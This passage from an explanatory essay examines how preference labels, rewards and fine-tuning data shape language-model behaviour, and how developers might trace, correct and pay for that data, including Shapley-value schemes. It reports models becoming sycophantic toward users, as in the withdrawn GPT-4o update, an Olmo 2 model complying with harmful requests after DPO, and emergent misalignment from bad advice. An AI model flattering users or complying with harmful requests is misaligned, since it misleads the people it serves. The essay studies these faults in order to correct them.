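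In their experiments, preference labels also affected the language model by a second route. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned their models to imitate the answers that workers had chosen. Over the whole process, the share of a set of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, and most of that increase came from the fine-tuning. An overseer who examined only the reward model would have missed the main cause, even though the same workers' choices shaped both stages.

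An overseer could try to combine these methods by first finding the generated answers that pushed the model toward flattery in each round, then scoring the preference labels by how much they raised the reward for those answers. Neither paper tests this combination, and any mistake in the first step would carry over into the second.

### Direct preference optimization

Some developers train the language model on the preference labels themselves, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but a quantity computed from the language model takes the place of the reward:

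ℓ = −log σ(β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)])

The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer's likelihood, relative to the starting model, rises compared with the rejected answer's. Since the language model trains directly on the preference labels and the dataset stays fixed, an influence function can connect a label directly to the model's behavior. Li and colleagues computed influence scores this way for their DPO models.

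The gradient again contains one minus the probability of the worker's choice. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the gap is zero and this factor is 0.5 for every label. As the model learns, the factor shrinks for labels that agree with the rest and grows for those that don't. As with a reward model, it doesn't distinguish a worker who disagrees after careful thought from one who clicks carelessly.

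DPO trains on preference labels without a separate reward model, which gives an overseer who can choose the training method some reason to prefer it. Influence scores still have their other problems, such as varying between random seeds. The loop also returns if the developer asks workers to compare answers from the newly trained model and then trains again, because the first set of labels influenced the answers that the second set compares.

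### The weight of each reward signal

When a developer combines several rewards, a label's effect depends on how much weight its reward gets. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI wrote that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the feedback as entering through a reward model.

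Suppose the total reward is r₁ + w · r₂, where r₂ comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Doubling w doubles every rating's contribution to the reward. Removing any one user's ratings would hardly have changed GPT-4o, but a smaller w could have changed it a great deal. In a case like this, an overseer should examine the developer's choice of w rather than rank millions of ratings by influence, and a provenance record should include that choice.

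### Did feedback workers teach chatbots to "delve"?

Chatbots overuse certain words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. Scientists' use of ChatGPT is the likely reason. One popular explanation for the chatbots' overuse is that AI companies hired feedback workers in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common, and that these workers rewarded the English they knew. This explanation combines three claims: that the overuse comes from human feedback, that people who judge answers prefer such words, and that the workers' dialect explains the preference.

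The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 abstracts written in 2020. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been through later stages, including DPO. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the other's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The increase therefore arose after pretraining. But the later stages also included instruction tuning and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference labels. Juzek and Ward consider the other stages unlikely causes.

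The evidence for the second claim is weaker. In the first experiment, 201 participants in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words and showed no significant preference overall. They tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had learned to associate it with AI.

For the second experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. They left "delve" and 20 other notorious words out of the test. They excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the typical chatbot words 52.4% of the time.

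Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent even though each person gave up to 20. They also report a regression that allows for differences between people and between texts. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 50% is within the margin of error. The very small p-value they report for the regression comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The theory also fits badly for "nuanced", the word that increased most in Llama's output. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

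A slight preference, if real, could still become a visible habit in the model, even if it is too small for any worker to notice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. In the idealized calculation above, with β = 0.1, a gap of that size multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.6.

The third claim is still conjecture. In their first study, Juzek and Ward searched a collection of English from different countries and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, and a word as rare as "delve" might appear only a few times in one, so the search neither supports the dialect theory nor rules it out. Two other explanations are that feedback workers tend to be young and favor words that were already spreading, and that they are in a hurry and take impressive vocabulary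 as a sign of quality. If haste is the explanation, workers from any country might have produced the same habit under the same conditions.

Neither study tested real feedback workers or traced "delve" to actual preference labels. A developer could trace it by balancing the preference data so that the word appears equally often in chosen and rejected answers, then retraining and counting how often the new model uses it.

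### A word traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit that the company could investigate internally. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The word was roughly 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

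OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it believes that reusing model-written answers as training data helped the habit spread.

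OpenAI didn't need influence functions for this investigation. It used stored answers, the scores each reward had given them, and a comparison between similar answers, none of which an outsider studying "delve" has. It traced the behavior to a reward signal but not to a person. OpenAI's account doesn't explain whether feedback workers' choices, written criteria or something else made that reward favor goblins. The company could still act by removing the reward and filtering the training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the discovery, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

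### Rubrics and expert-written tasks

Developers such as Anthropic still use preference labels alongside checkable tasks and rubrics, but it is hard to tell from their disclosures how much of a current model's behavior the labels account for. If Lambert is right that RLHF mainly affects style, preference labels are still a sensible place to look for the source of a model's flattery, but not of its skill at accounting.

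Suppose an accountant writes a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria for a financial memo. The language model writes a memo, another model checks it against the criteria, and the memo gets a reward of 0.7 for meeting seven of them. The first link is easier to trace here than with preference labels. If the developer has stored the result for each criterion, an overseer can delete one criterion and recalculate every memo's reward exactly, without an influence function or a new reward model. This memo would get 6/9 if it had met the deleted criterion and 7/9 if it had not.

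The grading model complicates this because it has to interpret the criteria, and "explains the risks clearly" leaves much more room for interpretation than "states the discount rate." If the trained model starts to write long lists of risks, the cause may be the accountant's wording or how the grading model scores clarity. Regrading the stored memos with a different model would help separate the two.

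Tracing a rubric's effect past the reward leads into the same loop as tracing a preference label's, because the language model writes its own training records. The accountant's effect also depends on what the model can already do. Many training methods compare each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts and reinforce those that did better, so a criterion that every memo or no memo meets has no effect on the comparison.

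The same is true of a problem with a checkable answer. If the model solves it with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.05 when it succeeds one time in twenty, and zero when it always fails. A very hard problem could therefore contribute nothing to this year's model and a lot to next year's, though its author's work is the same in either case.

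Matching text won't reveal these contributions. The expert supplies the problem and the answer, while the model writes all the reasoning that training reinforces, so its later replies may contain nothing the expert wrote. The developer can repeat the final training stage without one expert's tasks, but the result may hardly change if other experts wrote similar problems.

Mistakes by experts are also hard to recognize. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the model's attempts will usually be marked wrong, just as they are when a problem is too difficult. The few attempts marked correct will be those that reached the key's wrong answer, and training will reinforce them. To tell a hard problem from a faulty key, the developer needs someone else to solve the problem.

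## Using a trace to correct a model or judge a worker

Suppose the overseer has ranked her preference labels by their estimated effect on flattery. To correct the model, she doesn't need the ranking to be right about every label, because she can change the data, retrain the model and check whether it flatters less. If she uses the same ranking to decide which feedback workers to dismiss, she won't have a later check that could show she picked the wrong people.

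### The correction procedure

1. Define the behavior. Write test conversations in which a user states a false belief, and a rule for deciding which replies count as flattery. Set half of the conversations aside for the final check.
2. Rank the training records by influence, by how closely they match the behavior in the model's activations, or by having another model read them.
3. Read a sample from the top of the ranking, and another from further down for comparison.
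4. Remove the suspicious records, correct their labels, or add records that teach the opposite.
5. Retrain from the last saved model that had not yet seen this data. Do the same with an equal number of random records removed.
6. Count the flattering replies in the conversations set aside, and check that the model hasn't lost other abilities.

A fairly inaccurate ranking can still help correct a model. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 preference labels teach flattery, and the overseer's method flags 5,000 labels, including 1,000 of the harmful ones. Although four out of five flagged labels are harmless, removing all 5,000 gets rid of two thirds of the harmful labels and only 8% of the harmless ones, which will probably have little effect on the model's other behavior. If the ranking is useless, the retrained model will flatter about as much as one retrained without 5,000 random labels, and she will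 have wasted some computing time.

She also has to choose which stage of training to search, and preference labels may be the wrong place to start. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering users who ask for personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning on example answers was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

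This doesn't rule out human preferences as a partial cause. The chosen answers in the preference data were somewhat more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' activations. Larger commercial models, which had been through their own preference training, had also written much of the fine-tuning text, and Yang and colleagues could not measure the effect of that earlier training. Still, an overseer who examined only the preference labels of these three models would have missed most of the sycophancy.

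### Finding the data behind a behavior

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies the procedure to a fault that nobody had planted. During DPO, the open model Olmo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with a formatting instruction. One such request was for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The researchers compared the model's activations for compliant and refusing replies to find a direction representing the behavior. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched that direction. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

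Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies by 63%, without hurting performance in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Leaving out the data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced harmful replies the most, by 84%. The researchers could try this only because the dataset recorded which model wrote each answer.

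Goodfire also tried ranking the pairs by comparing gradients and by having GPT-5-mini judge their toxicity. Both methods did better than the activation method when the researchers removed a small number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The evidence that the removed pairs had caused the behavior came from the retrained models, not from the rankings.

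Other experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to a set of general questions were then misaligned. They tried several ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model with 12 random seeds each time. Removing random examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential ones lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55%.

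Five points is a modest improvement, but every example in this dataset was bad advice, so the remaining data was still harmful. In another test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, identified the bad half almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for influence functions), but filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A method that is better at recognizing bad records is evidently not always better at finding the ones that most affect the model's behavior.

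Kowal and colleagues tried filtering OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with a harmfulness score of 0.8.

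### When removing data doesn't help

Rosser and Lee got much poorer results with ordinary habits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that became more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling upset users that their feelings were valid. For most of these habits, removing the highest-ranked 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%, whichever ranking method they used. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with a word such as "feeling", so a good ranking could easily have put them all in the top 10%. When the researchers removed every bold marker from the training text, the model used bold as often as before.

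The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did reduce. One filtered model also stopped citing ethical frameworks, but it had barely learned to act as an assistant. This is why the last step of the procedure includes a check on other abilities.

The ranking methods worked better on a planted fault. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the model trained on them gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained. The rate fell to zero when a language model chose the examples to remove, to 2.7% when a classifier based on activations chose them, to 12.2% when influence functions were used, and to 13.9% when the examples were chosen at random.

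Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the ordinary habits were already in the model from earlier training, and that almost any assistant-like examples bring them out. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems also acquired these habits, some less strongly. A reader who tried to reproduce part of the work measured a score of 69% for the starting model, compared with the reported 29%, possibly because the questions were different. If the higher figure is right, there was less of an effect for the fine-tuning data to explain. The experiment was also small, using about 1% of the usual fine-tuning data. But one of the habits, telling users that their feelings are valid, is close to flattery, so the overseer should be prepared for removal to fail.

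Adding data can correct a fault caused by an imbalance in the training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that the open model Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that correctly rejected the premise. The model had learned to reject any question phrased that way. Removing these examples reduced the fault, and so did adding questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. The retrained models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time.

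The same model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. The fault came from how the developers had combined the records, none of which was wrong by itself.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI corrected a model without tracing anything to a person when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

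OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, published on May 2, describes several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The users' ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

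OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a model retrained without the ratings. Restoring the old version confirmed that something in the update was responsible, but didn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The rollback was enough to protect users, but apportioning blame would require knowing that share.

People at OpenAI had also missed chances to stop the release. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, later called this "the wrong call", and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Neither account blames individual users, feedback workers or employees. That seems right, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer has used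 the button as intended. OpenAI's remedies were to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI's 2026 investigation of the goblins likewise traced them to a reward signal. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers, but increased again in GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Investigators who read the data added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspicious words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic also found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up details from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

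A reward is easier to correct when its parts are visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that scores answers on a list of named traits and learns a weight for each trait from preference labels. In one experiment, the labels came from Google's Gemma model, guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The weight for sycophancy came out positive, although those principles discourage sycophancy. A designer can forbid a positive weight for that trait without identifying the labels that produced it. Models trained with a penalty on sycophancy were less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

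### Why the same ranking can be unfair to a worker

Suppose a company uses influence scores to test its 1,000 feedback workers, 20 of whom are careless. The test flags 80% of the careless workers and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Careful | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged workers are careless. Careful workers outnumber careless ones by 49 to 1, so they make up most of the flagged workers even though the company flags only 10% of them. For half of the flagged workers to be careless, the company would have to cut that 10% to about 1.6%.

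The test would still be useful for correcting the model. If everyone supplied the same number of labels, dropping the labels of all 114 flagged workers would remove 80% of the careless work and keep 89% of the data, and the retrained model might well improve. A manager could easily take this as proof that the flagged workers were bad, even though 98 of them had done nothing wrong and the improvement came from removing the work of the other 16.

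Testing the flagged workers again helps only if the two tests tend to misjudge different workers. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 13 careless and 10 careful workers would fail both. But a careful worker who failed the first test because she has an unusual view of what is offensive will probably fail the second for the same reason.

Even a perfect influence score would not measure carelessness. Whoever wrote the corrections about James Watt and the airplane gave accurate answers, but those answers taught Tülu 3 to deny a fact about Franklin. An influence score that ranked those answers at the top would correctly identify the cause. Similarly, Kowal and colleagues could leave out 95% of the OpenAssistant examples without reducing the model's measured ability, but that doesn't mean 95% of the contributors' work was poor.

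A worker's score can also depend on which model the company trains. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores from different models on the same bad advice. The correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. The same work could therefore count as harmful in one model but not in another.

### Minority views and the people who write instructions

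Influence scores tend to put dissenting workers near the top of a ranking. Whether dissent is a mistake depends on what the company asked for. Coyne argues that testing workers against the designers' answers makes sense when the workers' job is to extend the designers' judgment. Agreement among workers can be a reasonable test when they are judging facts. But neither test is appropriate when the company wants to know the range of opinion in a community, or has given a representative panel the authority to decide.

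The wording of the task should make the standard clear. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", and the same worker could honestly give different answers to them. A company that asked only which answer was better has a weak case for punishing a worker who used the wrong standard.

A worker's choices also depend on the mix of conversations they receive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The difference also depended on the subject and on how the workers were asked to judge. A worker who happened to get many conversations with users who were right could look biased toward flattery compared with colleagues.

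If the instructions told workers to prefer supportive answers, the workers who followed them most faithfully might have the worst scores for flattery. Whoever wrote and approved the instructions would then be mainly responsible, so a company should check the effect of its instructions before it examines individual workers.

### Fair quality checks

There are still good reasons to check individual workers. Some people click at random or submit a chatbot's choices as their own, and a few of them can supply many labels. Careless work can cause harm, for example when the model answers medical questions. Careful workers also lose out if the company responds to bad labels by distrusting all workers or cutting everyone's pay.

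A company can test for carelessness without tracing anything through a model. It can mix in comparisons with clear answers, such as one where a reply gets a simple sum wrong. Suppose each worker gets 40 of these, and anyone with fewer than 28 correct fails. A worker who chooses at random would fail more than 99% of the time. A careful worker who gets 90% right on average would fail about one time in 11,000. If the 20 careless workers among the 1,000 above choose at random, this check would almost certainly catch at least 18 of them and would probably flag no one else.

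A worker who is careless only part of the time and averages 75% would usually pass the check. The company's answers must also be beyond reasonable dispute. If 12 of the 40 are matters of taste on which a careful worker disagrees with the company, she can expect to match only about 25 and will probably fail. Repeating a few comparisons later avoids this problem, because it tests whether workers give the same answers again. Very fast answers are also a reason to look more closely, though an experienced worker may just be quick.

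Influence scores are best used to choose which labels a second person should read. That person should judge the labels without seeing the original choice or the score. The company should review a random sample of labels from unflagged workers in the same way, since otherwise it can't tell whether the flagged workers make more mistakes than anyone else.

Before a company dismisses a worker or withholds pay, it should show the worker the disputed labels, the instructions in force at the time, and the standard it says they failed to meet. The worker should be able to explain their choices to someone who did not write the instructions and can overturn the decision. If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore any lost pay and correct the worker's record, including any copy the vendor holds. Labor law on automated management may already require some of this.

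Before an appeal is decided, the company can protect the model by leaving the disputed labels out of the next training run, and still pay for them. If the reviewer sides with the worker, the company can put the labels back.

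## Dividing credit among contributors with Shapley values

A company can correct a model or review a worker by examining one behavior or one person at a time, but a payer has to divide a fixed sum among all the contributors. This requires data valuation, which assigns each record or contributor a number for its worth to a model's overall performance. Using the leave-one-out effect as that number fails even with three contributors and perfect measurements, although it seems a natural choice.

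### Why leave-one-out effects can't divide a sum

Suppose A and B supply identical data. A model trained on either copy, or on both, is worth $6. C supplies different data worth $4, and a model trained on everything is worth $10.

A and B have identical data, so removing either copy changes nothing. Removing C's data lowers the value from $10 to $6. The leave-one-out effects are $0, $0 and $4, which leaves $6 of the $10 unassigned. If the payer scales the scores up to pay out the full $10, C gets all of it. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, reject leave-one-out payments because two sellers with identical data would earn nothing, however useful the data was.

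The effects can also add up to more than the model is worth. If a model worth $10 needs both a rule from one person and an example from another, each person gets full credit, so the payer would owe $20.

Another option is to pay each person the value their data adds when they join. If A joins first, then B, then C, they get $6, $0 and $4. These payments always add up to the total, but they depend on the order in which people join. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) compares this to a jigsaw puzzle that has no value until it is complete. Whoever places the last piece gets all the money, so everyone hides a piece and waits to place it last.

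The game theorist Lloyd Shapley's solution was to average what each contributor adds over every possible order. A adds $6 in the half of the orders where A comes before B and nothing in the rest, so A's average is $3. B's is also $3. C adds $4 in every order. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to $10. In the jigsaw puzzle, each piece comes last equally often, so every piece gets an equal share. Likewise, the ten people who posted one copy each of a poem would each get a tenth of the credit.

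In general, let v(S) be the value of a model trained on the data of a group S, and let n be the number of contributors. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. The second bracket is what i adds to that group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining B, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both:

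⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 0 = 3

Two groups of researchers applied Shapley values to training data in 2019. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) tested them on datasets containing wrong labels by inspecting the records with the lowest values first. This found the errors faster than ranking by leave-one-out effects, which did about as well as inspecting records at random on two of the three models. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) worked on faster ways to calculate the values. But Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* that, in Jia, Dao and colleagues' experiments, leave-one-out effects estimated with influence functions correlated highly with Shapley values and took much less computation. Leave-one-out effects may be good enough for ranking contributors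 whose data rarely overlaps.

### The axioms as principles of pay

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a proof that it is the only rule satisfying four axioms. The axioms are reasonable mathematical requirements, but each is open to dispute as a principle of fair pay.

The efficiency property requires the payments to add up to the total value. A payer with a fixed sum to divide needs this, but if that sum is the model's entire value, nothing is left to pay for engineers or computing. Someone therefore has to decide the contributors' overall share first. In *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report to a French advisory council on copyright, Farchy and Blain (2025) separate this question from how to divide the money among works. They recommend setting the overall rate by what a model is for, with the highest rates for specialized cultural models whose output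 competes with the works they use.

The symmetry axiom requires equal pay for two people whose data would add the same amount to any group of other contributors. A and B each get $3, even if A spent a year collecting the data and B copied it overnight. Without B, A would get $6.

The null player axiom assigns no credit to a person whose data adds no value to any group of contributors. An expert whose problem is too hard for the current model would therefore earn nothing, whereas a wage would pay her for the work.

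Linearity requires that a contributor's pay for two uses of a model equal the sum of their pay for each. This lets the payer value each customer conversation separately and add up the results. But it also rules out a guaranteed minimum payment or a rate that falls as a contributor's earnings grow, either of which a payer might want for fairness.

None of the four axioms depends on how long a person worked or whether they agreed to the use of their data. If someone rejects one of the axioms, many other rules satisfy the remaining three, and the uniqueness proof gives no reason to prefer Shapley's.

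### The number of groups

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every possible group of contributors, and n contributors can form 2ⁿ groups. Three contributors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion. For Olmo 3's pretraining documents, the number of groups has more than a billion digits.

Sampling is the most direct way to estimate Shapley values without training a model on every combination of contributors. The payer picks a random order, adds contributors one at a time, retrains after each addition and records how much the model's performance changes. Over many random orders, the average change from adding each contributor approaches their Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou save further time by stopping each order once the model is nearly as good as one trained on everything, and counting the remaining contributions as zero.

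Sampling gives only approximate Shapley values. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of random orders needed for a given margin of error grows only in proportion to the number of sellers. But with 1,000 sellers, the average share is 0.1% of the total, so a margin of 1% of the total would be ten times the average payment. Cutting the margin to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many orders, and each order may require training hundreds of models.

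### Changing the weights

Some alternatives to the Shapley value change how much each position in the order counts. This table gives the average amount that each person in the example adds, in dollars, by when they join:

| | Joining first | Joining second | Joining last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

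The Shapley value gives the three positions equal weight, while leave-one-out uses only the last. Beta Shapley lets the designer favor early or late positions. Favoring early positions helps in a large dataset, where a record that joins late adds almost nothing and random variation between training runs can hide its effect. But the designer gives up efficiency, the guarantee that the shares add up to the total. For example, if all the weight were on the first position, contributors would be owed $16 from a fund of $10.

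Data Banzhaf, which aims to make values less sensitive to randomness in training, gives every group the same weight. Middle-sized groups count most in total because there are more of them. For A, the three positions get weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, which again gives $3. But Banzhaf values needn't add up to the total. In a ten-piece jigsaw puzzle, a piece adds value only when the other nine are already in place. Only one of the 512 possible groups of other pieces meets that condition, so the ten payments would total less than 2% of the puzzle's value.

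Both methods still have to estimate the values of many groups, so the payer needs sampling as well.

### Values from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, a method that requires no retraining. It treats each training step as a game in which the records used in that step share credit for the change in the model's loss on a validation set. A single step changes the model so little that the records' combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, which allows a simple formula for the Shapley value. The fastest version compares gradients as TracIn does, but adds up the results over every training step instead of a few checkpoints.

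With enough memory, this version takes about as long as ordinary training. In tests on GPT-2, its estimate of how much a step changed the loss was generally off by less than 10%, and a version that includes curvature was off by less than 4%. The researchers also found that a training text contributed substantially even when the validation text was a complete rewrite of it on the same topic. If the values are right, a payer who looked only for copied wording would miss that contribution.

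The method omits the main idea behind the Shapley value, averaging over different orders. It covers different groups within each step, but always starts from the model that the actual earlier steps produced. If that model learned A's data before it reached B's identical copy, B's gradient would be small and A would get most of the credit, only because A's data came first.

The payer also has to choose the validation data before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* notes. The Shapley values therefore can't reflect uses that customers find for the model later.

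### Valuing groups of contributors

A payer can reduce the number of combinations of participants to test by treating everyone who supplies data through one organization as a single participant. The calculation would then no longer measure what each member contributed.

Bax uses a variant called the Owen value to keep some of that detail. It averages over the orders in which whole groups could join, and over the orders of the members within each group. He shows how to calculate it exactly in a reasonable time, but only for two simple kinds of model. One kind sorts cases into bins and decides by counting the labels in each bin. All records in a bin with the same label have the same Shapley value, so when there are two possible labels, four calculations are enough for the whole bin, however many records it holds. The other kind decides by a vote among the most similar records. Language models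 work in neither way, so these methods don't apply to them.

### How much the designer's choices matter

In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) tested how much payments could depend on seemingly minor technical decisions. They generated artificial data with two classes and trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the classes apart. Each data point stood for one person's contribution. A typical experiment used 5,000 points, divided into batches of 200, and used Beta Shapley to value each point by its effect on accuracy.

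When the weighting favored small groups, the most valuable data point was worth 7.34 percentage points of accuracy. When it favored large groups, the highest value was only 0.7 percentage points. The first weighting roughly measures what a data point adds to 25 others, and the second what it adds to 175. Both measures are legitimate, and the axioms settle the choice of weighting only by requiring equal weights.

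If the payer divided a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, the size of the highest value wouldn't matter by itself. But the weighting that favored large groups also produced more values close to zero and a larger share of negative ones. Vincent and Hecht suggest that a payer who insists on individual payments should use a weighting that favors small groups, to help avoid concentrating the money on a few people.

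The number of classes and the weighting also interacted. Going from two classes to 16 lowered the highest value under the small-group weighting from 7.34 to 2.90, but spread the values out under the large-group weighting. A designer who merges categories to save computing time could therefore unintentionally change who gets paid.

Working in batches may also hide overlaps. If A and B were in different batches, each would appear to have unique data worth $6, and the payer would spend $12 on data worth $6. Batches still seem workable for many purposes, since values from batches of 100 and 200 had a correlation of 0.85 under the small-group weighting.

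Vincent and Hecht's preferred solution is to value data coalitions, groups of contributors who offer or withhold their data together. With ten coalitions, calculating exact Shapley values would require training 1,024 models, while calculating leave-one-out effects would require training about ten. The designer would also have fewer decisions to make, because each coalition could choose how to divide its payment among its members.

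Arithmetic shows that grouping reduces the computation needed for valuation, but there is less evidence that it makes the results less dependent on the designer. The grouping experiment used only leave-one-out effects and coalitions of equal size, so it didn't test whether the choice of weighting matters less for groups. Leave-one-out effects also have the same fault for groups as for individuals, since two coalitions with overlapping data could both score close to zero. Although 1,024 training runs may be realistic for a small reward model, they are far too many for pretraining a large language model.

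### Choices that no formula settles

Every valuation rule needs a test that assigns a trained model a number, v(S). Ghorbani and Zou stress that a record's value depends on the learning algorithm, the test and the rest of the data. If the payer in the example changes the test so that C's subject counts twice as much, C's data becomes worth $8 and the total becomes $14. With the fund fixed at $100, C's payment rises from $40 to about $57, and A's and B's payments fall from $30 each to about $21, though nobody's data has changed.

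The choice of test partly determines who gets paid, as does the choice of behavior measure in an influence formula. Vincent and Hecht suggest using a test that emphasizes how well the model serves disadvantaged groups, so that contributors whose data improves the model for those groups earn more. A company could also choose a test that favors its cheapest suppliers, so contributors have reason to ask for a say in choosing the test before anyone computes a score.

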